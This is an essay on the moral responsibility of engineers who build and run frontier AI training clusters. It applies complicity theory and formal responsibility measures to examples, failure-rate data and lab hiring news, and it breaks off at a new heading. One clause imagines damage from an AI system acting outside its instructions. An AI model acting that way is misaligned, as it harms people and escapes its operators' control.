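# Moral responsibility of the engineers who build AI training clusters and run frontier training

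## The engineers' work and the charge of complicity

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their training engineers build training clusters (thousands of AI chips networked to work on one training run), write the software that runs the clusters, or design and carry out the large training runs. Every later use of a frontier model depends on this work. This raises the question of whether, if frontier development is wrong, these engineers are more to blame than the colleagues who sold the product, signed the contracts or tested the model for safety.

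Suppose a network engineer maintains a training cluster at one of these companies. A switch fails in the middle of a long run, several hundred chips drop out, and she finds the fault and has the run going again by morning. Months later the company releases the model. A criminal gang uses it to break into a hospital's computers, and patients die. How much of the blame is hers?

It is easy to argue that the engineer bears hardly any responsibility, or quite a lot, but both answers assume something about how companies make a model and who decides what along the way. The case for hardly any is that she wrote no malicious code and never met the gang, and somebody else would probably have found the fault if she had been ill that night. The case for quite a lot is that the gang would have had no model to use without a working cluster. Asking for her share also assumes that somebody did wrong, and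 it matters a good deal who that was.

### From the building site to release

The work begins with land and electricity. A lab can rent both, along with the machines: OpenAI did not own significant amounts of AI computing hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Anthropic now wants sites of its own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found the plan in the company's S-1, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

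Data-centre builders, the first of four kinds of training engineer, turn such plans into working halls of machines. OpenAI's job advertisement *Datacenter NetDeploy Lead* is for someone to run the physical installation of the network, on a team that follows a project from site selection to full buildout. Another OpenAI advertisement, *Hardware Operations Engineer*, is for a team that keeps the equipment reliable over its whole life, on campuses that the company designs for the next generation of frontier training and for running the finished models. Many people do the same job without working for a frontier lab. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an October 2026 analysis of the S-1, includes Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI among the suppliers, and their halls need builders too. If building the hall makes a person complicit, many people outside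 the labs are also complicit.

No single chip can hold a frontier model or get through its training data in a reasonable time, so thousands of chips divide the work and constantly exchange results, and one slow link can leave the rest waiting. The engineer in the opening case has a real counterpart in OpenAI's *Network Operations Engineer, AI Networking*, who operates and improves the networks connecting the company's GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), storage and management systems. These networks serve both training and inference, which means running a finished model for users. Anthropic's *Network Engineer, Capacity and Efficiency* joins a team that looks after a backbone moving petabytes of data between training clusters, inference machines and storage. Such an engineer keeps the traffic moving whatever it is for, and some of it is for safety research. Anthropic tells applicants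 for its infrastructure jobs that every breakthrough in that research, like every user's conversation with its model Claude, depends on the systems they will build.

Cluster software engineers write the training software that makes the chips work as one machine. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through a different portion of the data. After every step, the groups average their proposed corrections to the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that all the copies stay identical. When a model is too large for one chip, the software also splits it into pieces and passes intermediate results between them. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, ML Networking* role covers the layer between the chips and the high-speed network. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Fleet Infrastructure* role covers scheduling, quotas for who may use how many GPUs, and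 automatic set-up of new clusters. The opening case falls partly under this job and partly under the data-centre builder's.

Much of the skill lies in coping with breakdowns. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory's summer school on large-scale computing, Foreman (2026) spent about half an hour on starting a run and about an hour on keeping it going to the end. His remedies include checkpoints (saved copies from which a run can resume after a crash) and software that restarts the run automatically. Argonne is a US government laboratory and its runs are not frontier runs, but breakdowns are a bigger problem in larger runs. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in remarks reproduced on the web page *GPT 4.5* that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the software it had used for GPT-4.

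Meanwhile, other staff collect text, code and images, filter them and decide on the mixture. Before anyone commits the whole cluster, researchers test their ideas on smaller models in what the industry calls derisking runs. A change that helps at several small sizes has a fair chance of helping at a large one, and testing a change that fails uses comparatively little compute.

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, can then start. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over a very large amount of data, and the largest runs take months. The pretraining researcher designs the model and chooses the mixture of data and the settings that keep the process stable. Job titles do not always separate this person from the cluster software engineer. For example, Anthropic's *Staff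 Infrastructure Engineer, Pre-training* works within the pretraining team. Observer reported in May 2026 that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic's pretraining unit to build a team that would use Claude to speed up pretraining research.

The run lead ranks above the researcher and decides what the lab trains, at what scale and with what data. Karpathy's new manager, Nick Joseph, is probably the closest publicly known example. He was Anthropic's head of training, with a team of over 40 people, when 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, interviewed him in May 2024. The interview covered Anthropic's safety policy and whether such policies would eventually need legislation and outside auditors. A run lead has a better chance than a network engineer of acting on their views about these questions.

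Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. Software or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL turns a system that continues text into one that carries out work. Testers then look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, the company's leaders decide whether and how to release the model, and other engineers serve it to the public. By then, most of the training engineers have moved on to the next run.

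### Where the computing power goes

For years, training consisted almost entirely of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, in which OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

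The change came around September 2024 with reasoning models, which developers train by RL to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that might once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could use the new methods to reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Later training rises from about 1 per cent of the total to about 9 per cent, although spending on it stays the same. Epoch AI warns that the size of the saving is a rough estimate and varies with the test. Still, it fits what OpenAI seems to have done, since GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

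According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, so all the improvement over 18 months came from later training. OpenAI has not published these details, which outside analysts have inferred. If they are right, RL staff can fairly claim most of the progress in that period. But three generations of products also depended on the same pretrained model, so pretraining's small share of new spending is a poor guide to how much depended on the people who did it.

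Some experimental evidence supports that caution. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula that predicts how often a model solves a task at the first attempt, given its pretraining and the compute used for RL. Extrapolated to larger budgets, the formula predicts that the best share of compute for RL rises as the total grows. But the two stages are not simply substitutes, because a model with lower pretraining error scored higher for the same amount of RL, and more pretraining data made scores climb faster as RL increased. Nobody carried out the larger runs in the forecast, so the trend deserves more trust than any exact percentage.

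Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs, including both pretraining and RL, accounted for less than half of the spending.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
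|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never released. MiniMax's figure depends on a very uncertain estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12 per cent without that model's family. The shares also measure spending, and experiments account for somewhat less of the computation than of the spending because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

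Anthropic's figures are more recent but less detailed. Tom's Hardware calculated from the S-1 that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, or 66 per cent. A year earlier, these uses took at least $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion, about 52 per cent. Both totals include pretraining, RL and experiments, which the analysis doesn't separate. OpenAI has grown much larger since its 2024 breakdown. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

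If the network engineer's employer resembles these companies, much of what her cluster does in a year never reaches a customer. The lab still uses its experiments to decide what to put into the final run, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who finds out what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A failed test run may leave nothing for anyone to misuse, but a successful one can shape several later models, some at other companies.

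### What complicity presupposes

Complicity is knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits (the principal wrong). The fullest account of it is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher. They hold that contributing knowingly is enough, even if the contributor doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in the act.

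A person can be complicit without being seriously to blame. In his review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013), Hugo Slim stresses that the book treats complicity as a matter of degree, and that to call someone complicit is first of all to tell them they have a case to answer. He mentions the book's example of a postman in Nazi Germany whose deliveries included death sentences. The postman's moral position is far more extreme than a network engineer's, but both keep a general service running, and some of what passes through it may be terrible. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the framework, gives the closer parallel of a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm. She contributes to the harm that others later do with it, but she has not joined in that harm and may not be blameworthy at all.

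Anyone who accuses engineers of complicity has to say what wrong they are complicit in. Frontier AI involves at least three possible wrongs, and a training engineer's connection to each is different.

The first charge is reckless racing. On this view, the company wrongs everybody else by exposing them to serious danger in order to stay ahead of its rivals. This is wrong even if no disaster follows, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers some support for the charge. He reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will take in outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He describes its core plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz is a commentator with firm views about AI risk, and the same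 passages can be read more kindly, since a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one.

Racing is also the wrong that training engineers are closest to, because large training runs make up much of the race. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people whose acts are part of a wrong from people who merely contribute to it. A run lead who presses for a bigger run to beat a rival may be one of the wrongdoers rather than just an accomplice, though nobody would say that of the person who replaced the switch.

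The hospital attack belongs to another type, the specific catastrophe or misuse. The gang is the principal wrongdoer. The company may also be a wrongdoer if it released the model without reasonable precautions, or if the damage came from an AI system acting outside its instructions with no criminal involved. Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the person could reasonably have expected when acting, so an engineer who had good reason to foresee attacks of this kind can be complicit before one happens, and even if the gang's plan fails. An engineer who had no such reason does not become guilty because the plan succeeded.

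The remaining candidate is what writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment, which is slower and harder to blame on anyone. Companies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, governments follow, and each step looks sensible to those who take it. Over time employers need fewer workers, and states need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ordinary people have had influence partly because powerful institutions needed their work and consent, and on this argument they lose that influence when the institutions no longer need either. The process involves no gang and possibly no single reckless decision, which is a problem for the charge of complicity because it requires someone else to have done wrong. A critic has to argue that the labs and their customers do wrong together by continuing when they can see where the steps lead, or that governments do wrong by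 failing to stop them. Someone who finds neither claim convincing can still think the outcome a terrible loss, but would not call the engineers accomplices to it.

Many people who work at frontier labs would reject all three descriptions. They argue that advanced AI could speed up medical research, make scarce expertise cheaper and raise living standards, and that each year of delay means deaths that earlier progress would have prevented. They also argue that other companies and countries will build it regardless of what any one lab does, so a lab that takes safety seriously improves matters by being at the front, where it can study the most capable models and influence the rules. In their view, all large technologies carry risk, and societies allow them when the expected good is large enough. On this view there is no principal wrong, and a network engineer who keeps a training cluster running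 is no more an accomplice than one who keeps a hospital's computers running.

The argument is serious, but it is weakest when the alternative to full speed is a slower path. Let B be the value of success, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the probability of catastrophe if the labs go ahead at full speed. Going ahead beats never building the technology whenever (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which holds even at a worryingly high p if B is large enough. But hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. Suppose that a slower path would lower the probability to q but lose D in delayed benefits. Full speed is then better only if D is greater than (p − q)(B + L). If a year's delay reduced the risk by one percentage point, full speed would be better only if the delay lost more than a hundredth of B + L. A large B therefore does not settle the matter in favour of speed, because it also increases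 what would be lost in a catastrophe.

Defenders of the labs can reply that no single company can bring about the slower path, and that delay might even raise the risk if it let careless developers catch up. In the formula, q may be no lower than p. Nobody has settled this factual disagreement. Another objection stands whatever the total is, because the people who would suffer in a catastrophe did not agree to the gamble, and many of them would see little of the gain.

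If the benefits justify frontier development, engineers are not complicit in a wrong merely by contributing to it, and the importance of their part is a reason to credit them. They could still be complicit in something narrower, such as one careless release. Lepora and Goodin defend a different position, that contributing to a wrong can be right when it is the only way to achieve some greater good. An engineer who takes this position admits that there is a wrong but argues that her part in it is justified.

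But if one of the three wrongs is real, the engineer's share of it depends on what she contributed. Lepora and Goodin offer several tests of a contribution, and later combine them with knowledge and purpose in a formula for blame. Essentiality is whether the wrong could have happened without the contribution. Proximity is how few choices and chance events lie between the contribution and the wrong. Irreversibility is how far the contribution locks in later steps or cannot be undone. For the engineer who replaced the switch, essentiality is the obvious test to start with, because a colleague on the next shift might have done the same repair a few hours later.

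## Whether frontier training depends on the individual engineer

The network engineer can have contributed to the training run even if it did not need her. She seems cleared of responsibility if the colleague on the next shift would have replaced the switch a few hours later, but Lepora and Goodin have terms for contributions that are neither indispensable nor irrelevant.

A contribution is definitely essential if it is necessary on every path by which the wrong could happen, and potentially essential if it is necessary on only some of them. A back-up assassin's contribution is potentially essential because the killing depends on her only if the first assassin fails. She is complicit even if the first assassin succeeds, because when she took up her position there was a real chance that the victim's death would depend on her.

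An act can also be definitely essential to a wrong because it is part of the wrong itself. Large training runs, for example, are part of the race between labs, but they would be only a cause of a later attack on a hospital.

The back-up assassin is complicit even if she never fires, because complicity again depends on what she could reasonably have expected when she acted. In a short account of the book for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) accordingly define complicity as a contribution that is causal or potentially causal. Suppose two equally skilled engineers take alternate weeks on call, and a fault that would have ruined the run happens to come in the first engineer's week. Neither could have known whose week it would be, so on this view they are equally complicit, even though the first looks far more important afterwards.

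A "potentially essential" contribution may be almost certain to be essential or have only a remote chance of being so, and Lepora and Goodin use centrality to measure the difference. Centrality is pM/pN, where pN is the total probability of all the ways the wrong could happen and pM is the total probability of the ways in which the contribution is necessary. It is 0 if the contribution is necessary in none of them and 1 if it is necessary in all of them.

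### An example with four paths

Suppose Lab X is trying to train a dangerous new system by the end of next year, and an engineer there wonders how much the effort depends on her.

| Outcome by the end of next year | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lab X has the system because she catches a fault that nobody else would have caught in time | 0.05 |
| Lab X has the system because others do what is needed | 0.60 |
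| Another lab gets there instead | 0.15 |
| Nobody has the system | 0.20 |

If the wrong is that the system exists, it happens in the first three cases, which have a total probability of 0.80. Her work is necessary only in the first case. If the wrong is that Lab X builds the system, the other lab's success no longer counts, and the total is 0.65.

| Description of the wrong | Her centrality | Centrality of Lab X's training engineers as a group |
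|---|---|---|
| The system exists | 0.05/0.80, about 6% | 0.65/0.80, about 81% |
| Lab X builds the system | 0.05/0.65, about 8% | 0.65/0.65, or 100% |

So a group can be essential even if no single member is. On the 0.60 path, Lab X has enough good people to manage if any one of them leaves, but not if they all do. The group's figure is therefore not the sum of its members' figures. Adding them would count a path three times if three people were each indispensable on it because each catches a different fault, and would leave out a path on which everyone has a substitute.

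How the wrong is described also matters, more so in the hospital case than in this one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance next year of an attack like the one on the hospital. Of that, 4 percentage points come from attacks with Lab X's model, 4 from attacks with another lab's model and 2 from attacks with ordinary hacking tools. Lab X's training engineers are then necessary for 40 per cent of the probability. The individual engineer is necessary for a thirteenth of Lab X's chance of success, so her centrality is about 3 per cent. A critic could raise the group's figure to 100 per cent, without any change in the facts, by describing the wrong as an attack with Lab X's model.

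This freedom needs some limit, or each side will choose the description that suits it. The best guide is who is complaining and about what. The patients' families complain about the deaths, which could have happened in several ways, so all of those ways count towards the total. Someone who accuses Lab X of reckless racing complains about what Lab X did, so it is no answer that another lab might have raced in its place. The description defenders favour, that somebody would have built advanced AI eventually, is usually too broad for either complaint, since the patients were alive this year and would have wanted to go on living.

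Centrality also overstates the difference a group makes, because it counts every path that ran through the group, even those where the system would have been built if the group had refused. Suppose that in half of the cases where Lab X succeeds, another lab would have reached the same point by the deadline if Lab X had failed. Without Lab X's training engineers, the chance that the system exists falls from 0.80 to 0.475, a drop of about 41 per cent rather than 81. Without the one engineer, it falls to 0.775, a drop of about 3 per cent.

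The paths in the table either reach the goal by a date or miss it, but much engineering has no such threshold. An engineer who makes a cluster 1 per cent more efficient takes nearly a day off a 90-day run. She is not necessary to the model, but if racing is dangerous because it leaves less time for precautions, she has cut that time by nearly a day. Lepora and Goodin allow for this by making centrality depend on the size of a contribution as well as on the probability that it will be necessary for the wrong. If frontier development is good, these figures measure credit rather than blame, and her share is equally small.

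Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person is excused because someone else would have done the same. Those who think so point out that refusing would have saved nobody. Their opponents use cases such as a firing squad of four whose bullets strike together. No single shot made the difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of the four contributed to the death. Katz, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, objects that Lepora and Goodin's causal definition raises the difficulty again in cases such as a single purchase from a company that does wrong, where one customer seems to change nothing. Some reply that the customer knowingly joins in the wrong, but Katz finds it hard to see a purchase as joining in anything. An employee joins in more obviously than a customer, since she works to a common plan with her colleagues. If she is replaceable, less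 depended on her, but this does not show that she contributed nothing.

### When any of three people would have caught the fault

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern deal with redundancy differently in *Responsibility and Blame*. They give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If he wins 11–0, no single supporter is decisive. Five others would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

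Now suppose three engineers are watching the same training run and all three spot a fault. Any one of them would have been enough. The run would depend on any one of them only if the other two missed the fault, so each scores 1/3.

The case of the repaired switch is harder because the engineer repaired it first and her colleague never did the work. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which two children throw stones at a bottle and one stone arrives just before the other. The child whose stone arrives second scores 0 because the bottle was already broken. The other child scores 1/2 if calculating the score requires supposing that the second child did not throw, and 1 if the fact that the second stone missed can be held fixed. By the same reasoning, the colleague on the next shift scores 0, and the network engineer scores 1/2 or 1 depending on which suppositions the model allows.

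Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says that the measure captures, at least qualitatively, how people divide responsibility. But it would be odd if a company could reduce its employees' guilt by hiring backups for them, as the measure implies. Chockler and Halpern note that it can also measure how well a system tolerates faults, since a score of 1/3 means that the system would survive two simultaneous failures. Labs want this fault tolerance, but a manager who assigns two more engineers to the same alarms cuts the first engineer's score from 1 to 1/3, while the resulting model is just as dangerous as before.

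*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also raises a technical objection, using a case in which an outcome requires one person and either of two others. All three score 1/2, although the first belongs to both pairs that can produce the outcome and the others to only one each. A training run, for example, might need a particular numerical specialist and either of two network engineers. The paper proposes using the Shapley value from game theory, which in this case is the share of all possible arrival orders in which a person's arrival completes a working team. The specialist then gets 2/3 and each network engineer 1/6, which is much closer to what most managers would say.

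Calculating any of these scores requires knowing the facts. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility that a person should expect before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire, but only one rifle has a live bullet. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, even though only one fires the fatal shot.

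An engineer might likewise expect a 10 per cent chance that she alone will spot a serious fault, a 30 per cent chance that she and two colleagues will all spot it, and a 60 per cent chance that no such fault occurs. Her degree of blame for the run's success is 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 1/3, or 0.20. Half of that comes from cases in which her colleagues would have spotted the fault without her. Centrality would count those cases only if there was some chance that both colleagues would fail.

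"Blame" is a misleading name for this number. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that moral judgement also requires considering a person's intentions and alternatives, which their definitions leave out. The number has a narrower use in showing how far redundancy spreads responsibility without eliminating it.

### What GPT-4.5 depended on

The labs publish little about who was indispensable to a run. One of the best accounts is a discussion OpenAI released in April 2025, in which some of the people who trained GPT-4.5 described how they did it. According to the quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the project started about two years earlier, when the team knew a large new cluster was coming, and took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. No single cluster had enough computing power, so the team spread the run over several. They started the run with known problems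 unsolved and fixed them during it.

The most famous of those problems is good evidence that one person can matter. The run was producing several kinds of error that seemed unrelated. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in torch.sum, the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the industry uses. One engineer, reading through the code, noticed that OpenAI's software was using a part of the function that hardly anyone else ever reached. A one-line fix cleared up all the errors.

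The story doesn't quite show that this engineer belongs on the first line of the table of paths, as the person who catches what nobody else would have caught. A vote implies that several people were already looking, and they would have come to the unpopular explanations once they had ruled out the popular ones. The crashes were also rare enough, by the speakers' account, that a less careful team might have ignored them. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the bug as leading to silent errors of correctness, which would have been more serious than an occasional crash. The fix may have saved weeks or saved the model, but the discussion doesn't establish which.

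The speakers also estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. This was a guess made in conversation by people who were proud of their work, but it fits their account that the systems OpenAI built for GPT-4.5 could, as Weights & Biases put it, retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability.

Working in a team of eight would make each member more important to the daily work, but less essential to the retraining if many people could fill the eight places. Suppose 200 people at the lab could. The retraining would depend on a particular member only if all 192 people outside the team were unavailable, so that member would score 1/193 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Whether the labs have that many substitutes depends on skills and hiring, and may be different for the most senior jobs.

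The estimate applies to a model that OpenAI had already trained once. The first time, engineers have to discover the problems before they can solve them. They record the solutions in software, and repeating the work mostly requires that software. The hundreds of people who worked on GPT-4.5 therefore made themselves less necessary to later models of the same size. Those models still depend on what these people found out, so their past contribution is no smaller.

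### How often large runs break down

Published failure rates help to show whether repairs like the network engineer's are rare or routine. Three companies have been unusually open about these rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers a cluster used to train the model Solar Open and, for comparison, gives Meta's figures for Llama 3, a 2024 model. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers the clusters of TikTok's Chinese parent company.

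| Run or cluster | Reported failures | Roughly how often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open cluster, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | One every three days | *From Detection to Recovery* |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | Eight a day | *From Detection to Recovery* |
| Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | Nine a day, at eight GPUs to a server | Salpekar and colleagues |
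| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | Eighty a day | Salpekar and colleagues |

The companies count failures in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the largest runs break down many times a day, and no team could keep one going if an engineer had to come in and find the fault each time.

Software does most of this work. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training despite the interruptions, and Wan and colleagues report up to 97 per cent for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Switches and cables caused 36 of the interruptions at Meta, or 5.3 per cent. To test its diagnostic program, Meta introduced about 1,500 faults. The program identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest. Each full analysis took less than five seconds. With a program like this and some spare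 servers, the run in the opening case might have resumed before the network engineer set out.

Restarting alone fixes some failures. *Leto* (2026) quotes a share of 22.7 per cent across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of a 256-GPU cluster. Lablup's software retries failed jobs repeatedly. There were only 12 series of retries, totalling 73 attempts, and four of the series (a third) ended with the job running. Manual recovery succeeded an eighth of the time, and its median interruption was 3.3 hours, compared with 1.9 for the retries. A failure may also do little damage even if nobody deals with it at once. In the main reinforcement-learning run described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the software saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a crash of the training job could destroy at most two steps of work.

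People still do the work that takes judgement. At Meta, 37 interruptions came from numerical faults, in which a machine keeps working but produces wrong numbers. The engineers traced them to seven servers, and finding a cause took between several hours and several days. In one case the only sign was that 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly become enormous. ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to find machines with a similar fault.

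Automatic recovery can also get stuck. During the training of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the loss (the measure of the model's errors) kept jumping at about the same point. The run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times without getting past that point, and continued only after going back to a checkpoint 500 steps earlier. People made some of these restart decisions by hand, and software made others. Going further back is a small decision, but someone has to recognize that restarting from the same checkpoint will keep failing.

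Even this kind of work is becoming less dependent on people. *Plumbline* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates failed training jobs. The agent forms a hypothesis from the failed job's records, runs the test that needs the fewest resources to rule it out, and repeats this until it traces the failure to a line of code. When it has no hypotheses left that a single job can test, a human reviewer decides what to do.

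Some faults fall outside any one engineer's job. On the Solar Open cluster, a storage bottleneck that had been absent from tests with two to four servers appeared at about 60. Staff from five organisations found the cause by sharing their monitoring data, and Lablup concludes that no single team could have found it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's account of its reinforcement-learning runs, describes interruptions with several different causes. Some came from faulty GPU memory, and one came from a network fault that cut off the program scoring the model's attempts. Others happened because one group of chips received over 30 times its normal share of the work, which the engineers fixed by changing how the software divided the model.

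Engineers cause faults as well as fix them. In one month, ByteDance traced 92 incidents in its large jobs that showed one of three symptoms, and 47 came from its engineers' own code. An engineer who corrects her own mistake has only brought the run back to where it would have been without her, so any estimate of her contribution should subtract the harm of the mistake from the value of the repair.

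Given these figures, 0.05 seems high for the repair of a switch. If the run lasts 90 days and her absence would have cost six hours, she saved about 0.3 per cent of its length, which would decide whether the lab met its deadline only if the timing was extremely close. The figure is more plausible for someone who finds a numerical fault that could have spoiled the model without anyone noticing.

But she makes many repairs. Lepora and Goodin hold that how complicit a person is depends partly on how often she contributes. If an engineer deals with a hundred faults a year and each has one chance in a thousand of being decisive, the chance that at least one is decisive is about 9.5 per cent.

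The people who write the recovery software have a larger effect than those who use it. With Meta's old method, each failure at 100,000 GPUs stopped the whole run for about ten minutes, and only 44 per cent of the time went on training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, so that most groups can keep training while one recovers. At those rates, work that needs 40 days of uninterrupted training takes about 91 days with the old method and 50 with the new one. The new method therefore saves about six weeks, but the paper has 23 authors, and it is hard to say how much of the saving is due to any one of them.

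### "No training, no model"

There would be no model without training. This is the simplest argument for blaming training engineers more than their colleagues, but it supports less than the people who use it think.

The claim that there would be no model without training is about training engineers as a group. It does not follow that no model would exist without this engineer's work. In the example, Lab X cannot build the system without its training engineers, but if it does build the system, the probability that her work was necessary is one in thirteen.

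The same is true of many other contributions. The engineers would have had nothing to train on without chips, the lab could not have bought the chips or the electricity without money, and none of the work would have started without a decision by the lab's executives. If the wrong is that Lab X builds the system, each of these contributions has a centrality of 100 per cent, as the training engineers' work does. If the wrong requires the public to have the model, the people who release and serve it are necessary too.

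In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares his account of causes with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. The test treats something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. Chips, money, training and the executives' decision all meet this definition, and the test provides no basis for singling out one of them for special blame.

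Some contributions stand out, but not obviously the engineers'. Suppose Lab X's seven directors vote unanimously to go ahead with the run, when a majority would have been enough. Three other directors would have had to change sides before one director's vote became decisive, so each director scores 1/4 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Suppose also that the run employs 200 training engineers but needs only 150. Fifty others would have had to leave before one engineer's departure stopped the run, so each engineer scores 1/51. The run needs both groups, but a director's score is more than twelve times an engineer's.

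These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the result. An engineer whom a lab could not run without would score 1, higher than any director. A board that always did what the founder wanted might effectively have only one vote. The important factor is how many other people would have to refuse for one person's refusal to have an effect, and this varies far more among training engineers than the slogan suggests.

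A defender of the slogan could reply that 51 engineers acting together could have stopped the run, while most sales staff have no such power. That is a fair point about the engineers as a group, and perhaps a reason for them to talk to each other. But it does little to show that the network engineer who came in at night to replace a switch is to blame for more than the colleague who signed the contract for the chips.

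## Whether scarce skills add to blame

If the colleague who signed for the chips resigned, the company could find another experienced buyer within weeks, but some training engineers may be almost impossible to replace. A lab depends more on an engineer it cannot replace, so she may seem responsible for more of what it builds.

### Who has moved, and for how much

The labs pay as if the skill were scarce. Meta recruited Ruoming Pang from Apple in July 2025 with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million, according to Observer (2026). Pang had led the development of Apple's own AI models for almost four years, after about 15 years at Google. He stayed at Meta for seven months and then joined OpenAI, which has not disclosed his pay. The same report cites a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly $1.5 million a year in salary and shares for OpenAI's employees, but that figure covers staff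 in general and is a poor guide to the pay for any one job.

Several other well-known people changed employers in 2026. Observer reported that Anthropic hired Ross Nordeen, a founding member of Elon Musk's xAI, for its compute team in May, the same month Karpathy joined the company. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* also lists the researchers Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and Barret Zoph.

Chris Malone, who ran OpenAI's data-centre construction, left in August after 17 months, and neither he nor the company has said why or where he is going. Hess (2026), in *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, treats the case as a sign that even companies offering large pay packages struggle to keep people. But it is poor evidence that OpenAI could not replace him, because the company had reduced its need for his skills, even if they were still rare. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI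 data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, OpenAI had already divided his responsibilities among three other executives and was reportedly returning to the idea of leasing whole facilities instead of building them.

TechRadar counts Malone as the fourteenth senior person to leave OpenAI in 2026. The company had nevertheless released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found it clever but in many ways less useful than its predecessors. Not all fourteen worked on training, and OpenAI was also hiring, so nobody can tell how much sooner the model would have appeared if they had stayed. Still, a big lab can evidently lose senior staff one at a time and keep releasing frontier models.

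Nearly all this evidence concerns famous researchers and executives. The network engineer who replaced the switch belongs to a much larger labour market, since cloud providers, banks and telephone companies also employ people who can find faults in big networks. A newcomer would still need some weeks to learn the peculiarities of a frontier cluster. But if scarcity adds to blame, it adds much more to the run lead's blame than to hers.

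### What a high salary shows

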